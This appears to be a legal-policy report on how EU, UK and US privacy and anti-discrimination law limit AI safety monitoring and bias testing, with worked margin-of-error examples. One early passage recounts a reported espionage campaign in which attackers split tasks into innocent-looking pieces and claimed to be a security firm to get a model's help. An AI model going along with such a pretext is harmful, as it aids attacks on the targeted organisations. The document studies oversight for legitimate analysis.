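# When AI safety monitoring conflicts with privacy and anti-discrimination law

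## What monitoring needs and what the law protects

Safety monitoring of an AI system means collecting and examining data about the system or its users to find bias, misuse or misbehaviour by the system. Much of that data concerns people, such as applicants ranked by a hiring tool, chatbot users and customers whose accounts an AI agent opened. Privacy law limits what data a company may collect about them, who may read it, how long the company may keep it and whom the company may share it with. Anti-discrimination law limits what anyone may do with a record of a person's race or sex. Legislators wrote most of these rules before chatbots existed, and people who propose ways to oversee AI often assume that the data will be available.

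Testing software for bias can require the sensitive data that privacy law restricts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software did not use race as an input. It used predicted medical costs as a proxy for illness, and because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They could calculate this only because the hospital's records included each patient's self-reported race. In the EU, ethnic origin is among the most strictly protected kinds of data, and a company that wants to run the same test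 may not process it unless an exception applies.

Misuse detection conflicts with the privacy of conversations. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent individually, and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm. To recognise such a campaign, a person or program has to examine what account holders wrote, and that includes other users' messages about an illness or a divorce.

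The law can require a company both to keep and to delete the same records. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI had promised those users deletion, and European law gives people a right to it. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. Safety rules create the same conflict. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain system logs, while EU privacy law requires them to erase personal data that they no longer need.

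### The legal concepts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers nearly every use of personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, makes a log safer, but the log remains personal data for the company that holds the key. The GDPR also defines "processing" broadly. It includes storing a conversation or running a classifier over it, even if no human ever reads the conversation.

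A company may process personal data only on one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent and the performance of a contract are the most familiar, but the useful ones for monitoring are usually a legal obligation, where another law requires the processing, and legitimate interest, where the company relies on a good reason of its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A company must meet all three: it must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A chatbot company that scans for fraud will easily meet the first condition. The second is open to dispute because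 a narrower scan might be enough, and the third because nearly everyone scanned is innocent.

The board's guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms and other intermediaries, offer such a company some encouragement. They confirm that legitimate interest may be a suitable basis for voluntary searches for illegal content, and respondents to the public consultation supported this, according to the EDPB's report (2026). But a chatbot company whose service falls outside the Act would have to argue by analogy, and plenty of the misuse that worries AI developers involves content that is not illegal in itself.

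Article 9 of the GDPR places a further restriction on special category data. It forbids processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. Legitimate interest is not an exception. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European company can test a hiring tool for bias against women under far looser rules than for bias against Roma applicants.

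Three further principles affect daily monitoring, for example when a company stores a chatbot conversation. Data minimisation allows only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, so the company has to ask whether it needs the whole conversation or only a risk score. The EDPB lists such measures for web scraping, including precise collection criteria, filters that exclude some categories of data, and synthetic data in place of real data. Purpose limitation bars the company from using a conversation it collected to answer a question for an incompatible purpose. Looking for abuse of the service is probably compatible, particularly if the company told users beforehand, but giving the text to an outside research group is harder to defend. Storage limitation requires the company to erase the conversation, or cut its link to the user, once it is no longer needed for that purpose. This is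 hard to reconcile with safety work, because investigators often learn only months later which records mattered.

Confidentiality of communications is a separate, older protection. It grew out of the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, and it forbids outsiders to listen in on or record an exchange between other people. In the EU, the rule is in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. It fits messaging services easily but chatbots less well, because the company that might read a user's message is also answering it through its model.

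Anti-discrimination laws list protected attributes, such as race and sex, and distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In American law, disparate treatment (roughly, direct discrimination in EU law) means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact (roughly, indirect discrimination in EU law) means a neutral practice that harms one group more without adequate justification. Suppose a screening tool passes 100 of 200 male applicants and 60 of 200 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.6. An inquiry would start from that ratio, but the ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that the tool measures something the job requires.

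Nobody can compute the ratio without knowing which applicants are women. But if an employer uses that information to choose whom to hire, even to correct a disparity, it risks committing disparate treatment.

### One general law in Europe, many particular ones in America

The GDPR applies to hospitals, banks and AI laboratories, and each needs a legal basis before processing personal data. The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU and has since amended it. Canada's federal privacy statute for private companies also covers commerce in general, and its main legal basis is consent.

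In the United States, by contrast, a company may generally process personal data unless a specific law prohibits it. Federal statutes cover health providers and insurers, financial institutions, schools, and online services for children under 13. About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws of varying strength, and Illinois requires written consent before a private company collects a faceprint. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, including those that break their own privacy policies.

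Wiretap law also affects all of this. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of communications but generally allows it where one party consents. California and several other states require the consent of everyone involved. The Stored Communications Act limits when certain service providers may give others the contents of stored messages. Because these statutes carry criminal penalties and allow private lawsuits, legal departments pay more attention to them than to a general principle of minimisation.

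An American chatbot company can therefore read its users' conversations more freely than a European one, provided that it has told them and no wiretap statute prohibits it. But its legal position is less predictable, because the rules can change with the user's state, age or profession. Companies that serve the whole world often build one monitoring system for everybody and design it around the strictest rule they take seriously, which then affects users whom that rule was never meant to cover.

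### What oversight proposals take for granted

Six kinds of oversight come up again and again in AI governance, and all of them assume a supply of data.

Bias audits compare a system's decisions or error rates across groups. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires one each year for automated hiring tools, and its central measure is the ratio worked out above. Misuse detection after release is part of *Deployment Corrections* (2023), in which O'Brien, Ee and Williams propose that developers watch how people use a powerful model and stand ready to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Act has a related concept. It defines post-market monitoring, in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from a system's use, so as to see whether it must correct anything.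 (The provider is the one who develops an AI system, and the deployer is the one who uses it in its own work.)

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because an intention to misbehave may show up there first. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by operating software, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discusses the privacy risks of these measures. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental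 rights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings and information about its development, because sending it questions is not enough.

| Proposal | Where it appears | Data it needs | Legal concept it meets first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Local Law 144 | Applicants' sex and race or ethnicity, with the tool's scores or decisions | Special category data; disparate treatment |
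| Misuse detection after release | O'Brien and colleagues | Prompts, responses and account histories | Legal basis; confidentiality of communications |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Korbak and colleagues | The model's reasoning text, with whatever it repeats from the user | Data minimisation |
| Agent identifiers and activity logs | Chan and colleagues | A code for each agent, a link to whoever runs it, and a record of its actions | Storage limitation |
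| Incident reporting | AI Act, Article 73 | System records from before and after the event, and details of the harm | Special category data, where someone was hurt |
| Access for outside evaluators | Casper and colleagues | Model weights and internal states, training data, documentation | Purpose limitation; legal basis for sharing |

Monitoring a model's written reasoning also exposes personal data, even though it is meant to examine the model and not the user. When a model works on someone's tax return, its reasoning includes details such as that person's income, which the monitor reads along with the model's plans. An agent's activity log exposes even more, because an agent that books travel or answers mail records details of its owner's life and other people's, including people who never agreed to be recorded.

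### Four grades of conflict

These frictions call for different responses, though companies, regulators and campaigners tend to describe all of them as "the law prevents it". It helps to sort them into four grades.

- *Prohibition*: the law forbids the monitoring. A company that intercepted messages between two strangers, with the consent of neither, in order to look for AI-written fraud would be here in most places. Only a legislature can change the answer, or the company can find a different method.
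- *Costly permission*: the law allows the monitoring on conditions that take money, staff or time. Much processing under the GDPR belongs here, with its written impact assessments, access controls and deletion schedules. A company that declines to pay has made a choice, even if its public statement refers to an obstacle.
- *Legal uncertainty*: nobody can say with confidence whether the monitoring is lawful, and firms hold back. How far the old rules on confidential communications reach into a conversation with a chatbot is one such question. A regulator's guidance or a court ruling can settle it without any new statute.
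- *Contract barrier*: the obstacle is an agreement or a customer's demand, and no law requires it. The standard example is zero data retention, a term under which the AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after answering. The parties could agree on something else tomorrow.

The same practice can fall into different grades in different countries, and a conflict can move from one grade to another. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which grade applies. For example, a hospital may demand zero retention in its contract because it believes that health privacy law requires it. The barrier is then contractual, but it exists because of a legal uncertainty that a regulator could remove.

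### How the AI Act ranks itself against the GDPR

In Europe, much of the uncertainty comes from two large laws with different aims. The AI Act is a product safety regulation (Fazlioglu, 2026, *EU AI Act*), while the GDPR directly protects people's fundamental rights over their data. The AI Act therefore leads companies to gather evidence about how their products behave, but the GDPR presses them to gather less data.

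Article 2(7) of the AI Act gives priority to EU law on personal data, privacy and the confidentiality of communications. That law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations, and in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive. The two exceptions are Article 4a, on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and Article 59, on reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by an authority. The bias exception was in Article 10(5) until July 2026, when an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved and widened it.

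So a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by pointing to a monitoring duty in the AI Act. It can still use the duty as its legal basis, because a legal obligation is one of the GDPR's six grounds, but it must then keep the monitoring within the limits on data minimisation and storage. That basis is not available for voluntary monitoring beyond what the Act requires, which includes much of what AI safety researchers would like to see. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the AI Act, except for tests in real-world conditions, but the rest of EU law, including the GDPR, still applies. Respondents to the EDPB consultation welcomed the board's confirmation that the Digital Services Act and the GDPR have equal rank and that authorities must read them compatibly. The AI Act, by contrast, expressly gives way to the GDPR outside its two exceptions.

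Article 2(7) does not explain how to obey both laws at once. The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on this, but they are late. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* trace the project to a December 2024 board statement on the need to clarify how the two laws fit together. In November 2025 Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, expected the guidelines early in 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By January, a joint opinion from the EDPB and EDPS gave the date as "later this year". In March an EU official said that the guidance would not wait for pending amendments to the two laws and that a consultation draft would follow in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait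 for amendments*).

Around the time of the Parliament's vote on the AI omnibus, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a final version was still possible by the end of 2026. An EDPB legal officer had told a conference in Dublin that the text would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. It might also let companies combine the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment in one document. That would make some burdensome permissions easier to use without changing what the law allows.

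As of early December 2026, the guidelines appear to be unpublished, even in draft. The EDPB's announced results from its November plenary were a statement on South Korea, recommendations on data transfers within corporate groups, and a 2027 enforcement campaign on automated decisions in recruitment. Its calendar lists the next plenary for 15 and 16 December. Even if the board adopted a draft then, there would still be a long wait, judging by its Digital Services Act guidelines. The board adopted the first version of those in September 2025 and reported on the consultation a year later.

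The GDPR itself may change in the meantime. A second bill, the Digital Omnibus, would amend it, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so pseudonymised monitoring logs would mostly stay under the GDPR. They also backed a new Article 88bis. According to the German report *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026), it would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. The report adds that many providers already claim this ground for training, where its use is disputed.

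The Austrian privacy group noyb, in its statement *AI* of 23 October 2026, attacks the article as a nearly unlimited licence and argues that the safeguards the member states added merely repeat existing duties. The dispute is mostly about training data, but the word "operate" is broad enough that a company could plausibly bring misuse detection under it. Some monitoring that is now legally uncertain would then be permitted but burdensome. None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

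## Collecting sensitive data to test for bias in the EU and the UK

Of the six kinds of oversight listed earlier, only bias auditing has its own exception to the EU's ban on processing sensitive data. Since July 2026 that exception has covered nearly everyone who builds or uses an AI system in the EU. It permits processing that was previously prohibited, but using it is costly. Some legal uncertainty remains, mostly about small groups and about retesting after a model changes.

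### Why deleting ethnicity does not help

An algorithm can still discriminate by ethnicity after a company deletes ethnicity from its data. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, illustrates this with an example modelled on an audit of the Dutch student finance agency. A government body pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses an algorithm to pick out students who may be lying about their address. The algorithm uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. If students from one ethnic group more often take vocational courses and rent rooms close to their families, the algorithm will select them for inspection more often, including those who are honest.

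If the body knows the students' ethnicity, it can calculate how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity. It can also try to predict ethnicity from all three factors together, because factors that reveal nothing separately can identify a group in combination. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode are a poor substitute because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students who receive grants. Companies also estimate people's ethnicity from names and addresses, but this introduces errors. The auditors in the real case had no ethnicity data, so they tested for bias against groups outside the legal list. Van Bekkum accepts that such a test can give a first impression, but it cannot show the effect on a particular ethnic group.

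Equal selection rates can also hide bias. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. Training the second model requires group labels, so a company that has deleted its ethnicity data can no longer measure ethnic bias this way, although whatever bias the rest of its data contained is still there.

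### The Article 9 ban and its exceptions

The EU's anti-discrimination directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. All but age and gender are also special category data. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, concludes that the GDPR's ordinary rules allow developers to use age and gender data even to correct a bias in a recruitment tool.

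Conversely, trade union membership is special category data, but the EU directives do not prohibit discrimination based on it. Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France do so in their own laws. A French employer that wants to know whether its software marks down union members therefore faces the full Article 9 ban, as does an employer that wants to compare results for women of different ethnic origins.

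Employers can't easily rely on explicit consent to get around the ban. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that it can be when an employer is asking, because of the imbalance of power. Ruohonen treats consent as invalid in recruitment for this reason. Even if consent were valid, the answers would not represent all applicants if those who distrust the employer refused more often than the rest. A company could instead pay volunteers who are not looking for a job there, and their consent would be easier to defend, but the results might not show how its tool scores real applicants.

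The other possible exception is Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Fighting discrimination surely qualifies, but a company cannot rely on the exception directly. It needs an EU or national law that authorises the processing, and that law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and provide specific safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no member state with such a law for testing AI systems. Without valid consent, a European bank or employer was therefore prohibited from using data on people's ethnicity to test its software for bias.

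### What Article 4a permits

The EU supplied the missing law in the AI Act. The original provision, Article 10(5), would have applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with Article 4a on 27 July. Most scholarship on Article 10(5) is still useful because Article 4a(1) repeats its six conditions almost word for word.

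The six conditions follow a general requirement that the processing be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that phrase narrowly. Van Bekkum cites a 2010 case in which the court found a measure unnecessary because a less intrusive one could have worked, and a 2014 case in which it faulted the Data Retention Directive for lacking precise limits. Because a general wish to be fair will not meet this standard, a company should decide in advance which bias it is looking for, what method it will use, and how few people's data it needs.

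| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What it requires | In a test of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Substitute data | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively | The employer considers invented CVs first and can explain why they fall short |
| (b) Technical protection | Technical limits on reuse; state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Ethnicity sits in a separate file under codes, and recruiters' software cannot open it |
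| (c) Access | Strict, documented access controls and duties of confidentiality | Two named analysts can open the file, and each visit leaves a record |
| (d) No other parties | Nobody else receives the data or gains access to it | The employer does not send the file to the software's vendor |
| (e) Deletion | Erasure once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first | The employer erases the applicants' answers after fixing the tool |
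| (f) Records | The company's GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | A written justification exists for asking about ethnicity |

Meeting the conditions takes a lot of paperwork. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions, under their old numbering, into a checklist for companies. The checklist includes, among other things, whether logs record every access to the sensitive data, whether somebody is responsible for deleting the data, and whether the logs can be used to prove that it was deleted. A bank can manage this work, but for a firm that hires ten people a year, compliance may cost more than the test.

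Of the conditions, the ban on sharing (d) is the most likely to hinder the repair of a biased tool. Vendors build most hiring tools, so the employer sees the applicants but the vendor controls the model. Van Bekkum thinks the two need to cooperate, because a vendor in Greece cannot predict how its tool will treat applicants in the Netherlands, where even the ethnic categories differ. The ban stops the employer from giving the vendor its labelled records, and it also causes trouble for outside auditors. The employer can presumably still share totals, such as the number of minority applicants selected, as long as these identify nobody. Van Bekkum also thinks a provider may receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

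### Deployers, other systems and the missing duty

The new part, Article 4a(2), extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The change helps companies such as the Dutch dating app Breeze. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze was allowed, and indeed required, to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk systems, so under the old Article 10(5), as van Bekkum noted, Breeze would have had a duty to remove the bias but no exception allowing it to process the data for doing so. Article 4a(2) provides that exception. The extension also makes it less important whether a company counts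 as a model's provider. Under the old text, the right of an insurer to test a model it had fine-tuned from somebody else's depended on whether it counted as the provider, which can be unclear.

The extension may also loosen a limit on testing systems already in use. Van Bekkum read the old exception as covering only the data sets used to develop a system. In his account, the legislator deliberately left out bias monitoring so that companies would not process sensitive data throughout a system's life. Article 4a(1) is still tied to the rules on development data in Article 10(2), but Article 4a(2) is not. If van Bekkum's reading carries over, an employer may test the actual decisions of a hiring tool while the vendor that built it may examine only its development data, which is an odd result. Continuous collection still looks doubtful even for the employer, since the text refers to "detection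 and correction" and requires deletion.

Using the new permission is optional, as Article 4a(2) states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty under Article 10(2) to examine their data sets for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them, but the European Union's amending regulation postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare, according to the regulation's preamble. For about sixteen months, the maker of a hiring tool is therefore allowed to test it for ethnic bias but has no duty under the AI Act to do so. Anti-discrimination law applies throughout, so an employer that chooses not to test for bias is still liable for the outcome.

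The missing duty also makes it harder to find a legal ground for the processing. Article 4a lifts the Article 9 ban, but a company still needs a ground under Article 6. Van Bekkum considered legal obligation the most plausible, because Article 10(2) obliges providers to look for bias. That ground is hard to rely on before the obligation begins, and Article 4a(2) does not provide it. A private company will probably have to rely on legitimate interest instead. Preventing discrimination is a legitimate interest, but the company must then tell people about the processing and give them a chance to object. If many object, the sample will no longer be representative, which is also a problem with relying on consent.

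### A test with sixty applicants

Suppose an employer's tool ranks 600 applicants, of whom 60 belong to an ethnic minority. It selects 12 of the 60, or 20 percent, and 162 of the other 540, or 30 percent. The employer wants to know whether the tool disadvantages minority applicants in general or this year's difference arose by chance.

If the 60 are a random sample of the minority applicants the tool might meet, the 95 percent margin on their selection rate is

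1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. The underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 30 percent. At the bottom of that range the tool selects minority applicants at a third of the majority's rate, and at the top it treats the two groups alike. The gap between the groups has a margin of its own, about 11 points, because the majority's rate is uncertain too. So the measured gap of 10 points is not quite enough to rule out chance. It would have to be around 15 points before a test of this size could be expected to detect it four times in five.

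These numbers are ordinary for a medium-sized employer, and the margin of error grows quickly as groups get smaller. Among 30 minority women, the margin on a 20 percent rate is 14 points. Among 15 minority women over 40, it is 20 points, as large as the rate itself. Ferrara warns that auditors who compare such rates with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The thesis proposes tests that adapt to group size and mark out a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to tell whether a disparity exists. Auditors reporting honestly would often have to place the smallest minorities in this zone.

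The employer could reduce the margin by collecting more data, but halving it takes four times as many people, which would mean 240 minority applicants. Strict necessity and data minimisation favour using fewer people, and van Bekkum suggests that a company could often test a subsample. This works for the majority, because keeping the records of 180 majority applicants instead of 540 only raises the margin on the gap from about 11 points to 12. Halving the minority sample is much more harmful, because it raises the margin on their selection rate from 10 points to 14. A sensible employer would therefore ask everyone, keep all the minority answers, and delete most of the majority's at once. However, a regulator might not be comfortable with a file made up disproportionately of minority applicants.

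#### Can substitute data do the job?

Condition (a) requires the employer to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be effective. Such data would be effective for some questions. To test whether the tool reacts to names, for example, the employer can invent pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare their scores, without collecting data on anyone's ethnicity. A regulator could fairly ask why the employer did not try this first.

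Invented CVs cannot show how the tool treats real applicants, whose schools, career gaps and previous employers may act as proxies. Synthetic data modelled on real applicants comes closer, but it has to be built from a real sample with real labels, and van Bekkum notes that a company may need the exception even to build it. It also adds no information about the minority. An employer could generate 10,000 synthetic minority applicants from its 60 real ones and calculate a margin of error below one percentage point, but that figure would be meaningless because all the information about the group would still come from the same 60 people.

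So in this example the employer can probably satisfy condition (a) for measuring the selection rate of real applicants. However, an objector could say that if 60 people are too few to give a useful answer, collecting their ethnicity was ineffective and therefore unnecessary. The best reply is that the test would still detect a very large disparity, and that the employer could not have known the result beforehand.

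#### What happens after an update?

Condition (e) causes more trouble because it makes later versions harder to test. Suppose the employer finds a bias, has the vendor correct it and erases the ethnicity data. Three months later the vendor releases a new version. If the employer still had the data, it could run both versions on the same 60 people and see whose result changed. Without it, the employer has to ask a new group of people for their ethnicity. If the new version selects 9 of a new group of 60, the selection rate has dropped from 20 to 15 percent, but the margin of error on that change is about 14 percentage points, so the employer cannot tell whether the update made things worse.

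Ruohonen saw the problem in the old Article 10(5), because companies often retrain their models continuously after launch. The wording also means that an employer that finds and corrects a bias must delete the data immediately, while one that finds no bias has nothing to correct and may keep the data until its retention period ends. The employer with the biased tool therefore has less data for checking the next version.

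A company has a few options. It can ask each new round of applicants about ethnicity and test every release separately, though the margins of error will be wide. It can set a retention period that covers the next planned update and argue that it has not corrected a bias until it has confirmed the correction on the new version. That argument is reasonable, but no authority has endorsed it. It can also make anonymised or synthetic data from the sample before deleting it, which van Bekkum thinks the rules allow. That data would still have the limits of the original sample of 60, and it would go out of date as the applicants change.

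Neither the exception nor the duty in Article 10(2) specifies what size of gap counts as a bias, or how to assign people to ethnic groups. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that ethnic origin cannot be determined by a single criterion. A company can let applicants describe their own ethnicity or it can use fixed categories, and van Bekkum found no established best practice. The choice matters in a test of 60 people, because moving five of them to another category can change the result.

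### Was the exception needed, and is it too wide?

The academic case for an exception began with the practical problem described above. In *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch version of their 2023 article, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the Article 9 ban blocks discrimination checks in many situations. This seems right for ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation in settings like recruitment, where consent may not be valid.

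In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing to all providers and deployers of AI systems. The preamble to the EU's regulation now includes the argument that discrimination is not limited to systems on the high-risk list. It says that deployers can introduce bias through the way they use a system, and that software outside the list can also do harm, giving the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

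In Joint Opinion 1/2026, the EU data protection authorities (the EDPB and EDPS) supported the extension in principle. They acknowledged that testing creates risks for the people whose data a company collects, but undetected bias may harm many more people once a system is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. However, they objected to the drafting. The Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest, and the authorities wanted the strict standard restored for both. For systems that are not high-risk, they asked legislators to limit the use of sensitive data to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and to give concrete examples. They also worried that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies had a duty or an option, which affects the choice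 of legal ground.

They got much of what they asked for. By February 2026 the member states' draft recital contained the phrase "strictly necessary", according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and the final Article 4a applies that standard throughout. The final text describes the relevant harms in the same terms as the old Article 10(2) and sets no separate threshold of seriousness. Its only example is the permit and licence tools. It creates an option rather than a duty, which removes one uncertainty but leaves companies unable to rely on the legal-obligation ground.

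European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, jointly opposed the whole amending law. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they object that Article 4a will make highly sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They doubt that pseudonymisation protects anyone, because AI tools can now re-identify people in detailed data sets. They also see a gap in supervision, because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk class.

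The point about pseudonymisation is strong for hiring. A CV with a code in place of the name still lists a person's schools and employers, so a colleague could quickly recognise them. But Article 4a also limits access to the data and requires its deletion, which probably does more to protect applicants. The supervision gap is partly real. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities remain responsible for any processing under Article 4a, including by companies with low-risk systems. But the written justification under condition (f) stays in the company's files unless an authority asks for it, so a company that collected ethnicity data on the pretext of bias testing might go unnoticed for a long time.

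EDRi also fears the cumulative effect, because the separate bill to amend the GDPR would add another exception for sensitive data in AI development. That is a good reason to examine the second bill closely, but a weaker argument against Article 4a, which at least ties the data to a single purpose and requires its deletion. The more immediate concern is that companies may not use the permission. Using it is voluntary and takes a lot of work, and a test may uncover evidence that a rejected applicant could later use in court.

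### The UK's equality-monitoring condition

The UK passed the kind of national law that van Bekkum could not find in the EU member states. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation process certain sensitive data where necessary for "identifying or keeping under review" equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. It covers data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Before the GDPR, the Data Protection Act 1998 already allowed the monitoring of racial equality. Many British employers have long attached an equality form to their job applications. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which revised much of UK data protection law, left the condition in place.

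Paragraph 8 fits AI testing well, although it doesn't refer to AI. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an employer that suspects its CV-scoring software puts some religious groups at a disadvantage through proxies such as previous occupation. To check, the employer relies on paragraph 8 to collect the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants.

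An organisation may not use this condition to support measures or decisions about a particular person, so the equality form must not influence who gets the job. The processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. If a person gives written notice to stop using their data, the organisation must do so within a reasonable period. The organisation also needs a policy document that explains how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data. As in the EU, it needs an ordinary legal ground too.

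| | EU: Article 4a of the AI Act | UK: Schedule 1, paragraph 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data covered | All special categories | Ethnic origin, beliefs, health, sexual orientation |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | Necessary |
| Repeated review | Not mentioned; the text covers detection and correction | Expressly included |
| Substitute data | The company must show that it would not work | No separate rule, though it bears on necessity |
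| Sharing | Forbidden | Ordinary data protection rules |
| Deletion | Once the bias is corrected, or earlier if the retention period ends | When the purpose no longer needs the data |
| Individual opt-out | Depends on the legal ground | By written notice |

For the employer with 60 minority applicants, the biggest difference is the right to keep equality under review. A British employer can plan to test every release of its hiring tool and keep the ethnicity data for as long as that review requires. Four yearly rounds would give it 240 minority applicants and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the tool and the applicants stayed much the same, but hiring tools seldom stay the same for that long. It is more useful that the employer can run a new version on applicants whose ethnicity it already knows and see whose results change.

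## Collecting race and sex data to test for bias in the United States

In the United States, a company's freedom to test its software for bias depends mostly on its industry. American employers need no special exception to keep much the same equality records as British ones. In consumer lending, the main obstacle is anti-discrimination law, which bars credit card companies from asking whether an applicant is a woman.

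Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, compared credit, employment and health care and found that the law requires some companies to collect data on race and sex, forbids others from doing so, and lets the rest decide. Some of the rules they described have since changed, and the table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Setting | May the company ask about race and sex? | Main limit |
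|---|---|---|
| Loans to buy or refinance a home | It must ask | Applicants may decline to answer |
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | No, apart from self-tests and a few other exceptions | Regulation B |
| Small business loans | Covered lenders must ask about the owners, from 2028 | Many loans and details are now outside the rule |
| Hiring | Yes | The answers must not influence who gets the job |
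| Health care | Generally yes | Some insurers may not ask at sign-up |
| Other consumer services | It depends on the state | Usually consent; strict necessity in Maryland |

### Lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Its *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires a lender to ask anyone applying to buy or refinance their main home for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If the applicant declines, the lender must note ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from the person's appearance or surname. The lender need not follow up on blank answers in an online application without video, so a lender that works mainly online will have more gaps in its data.

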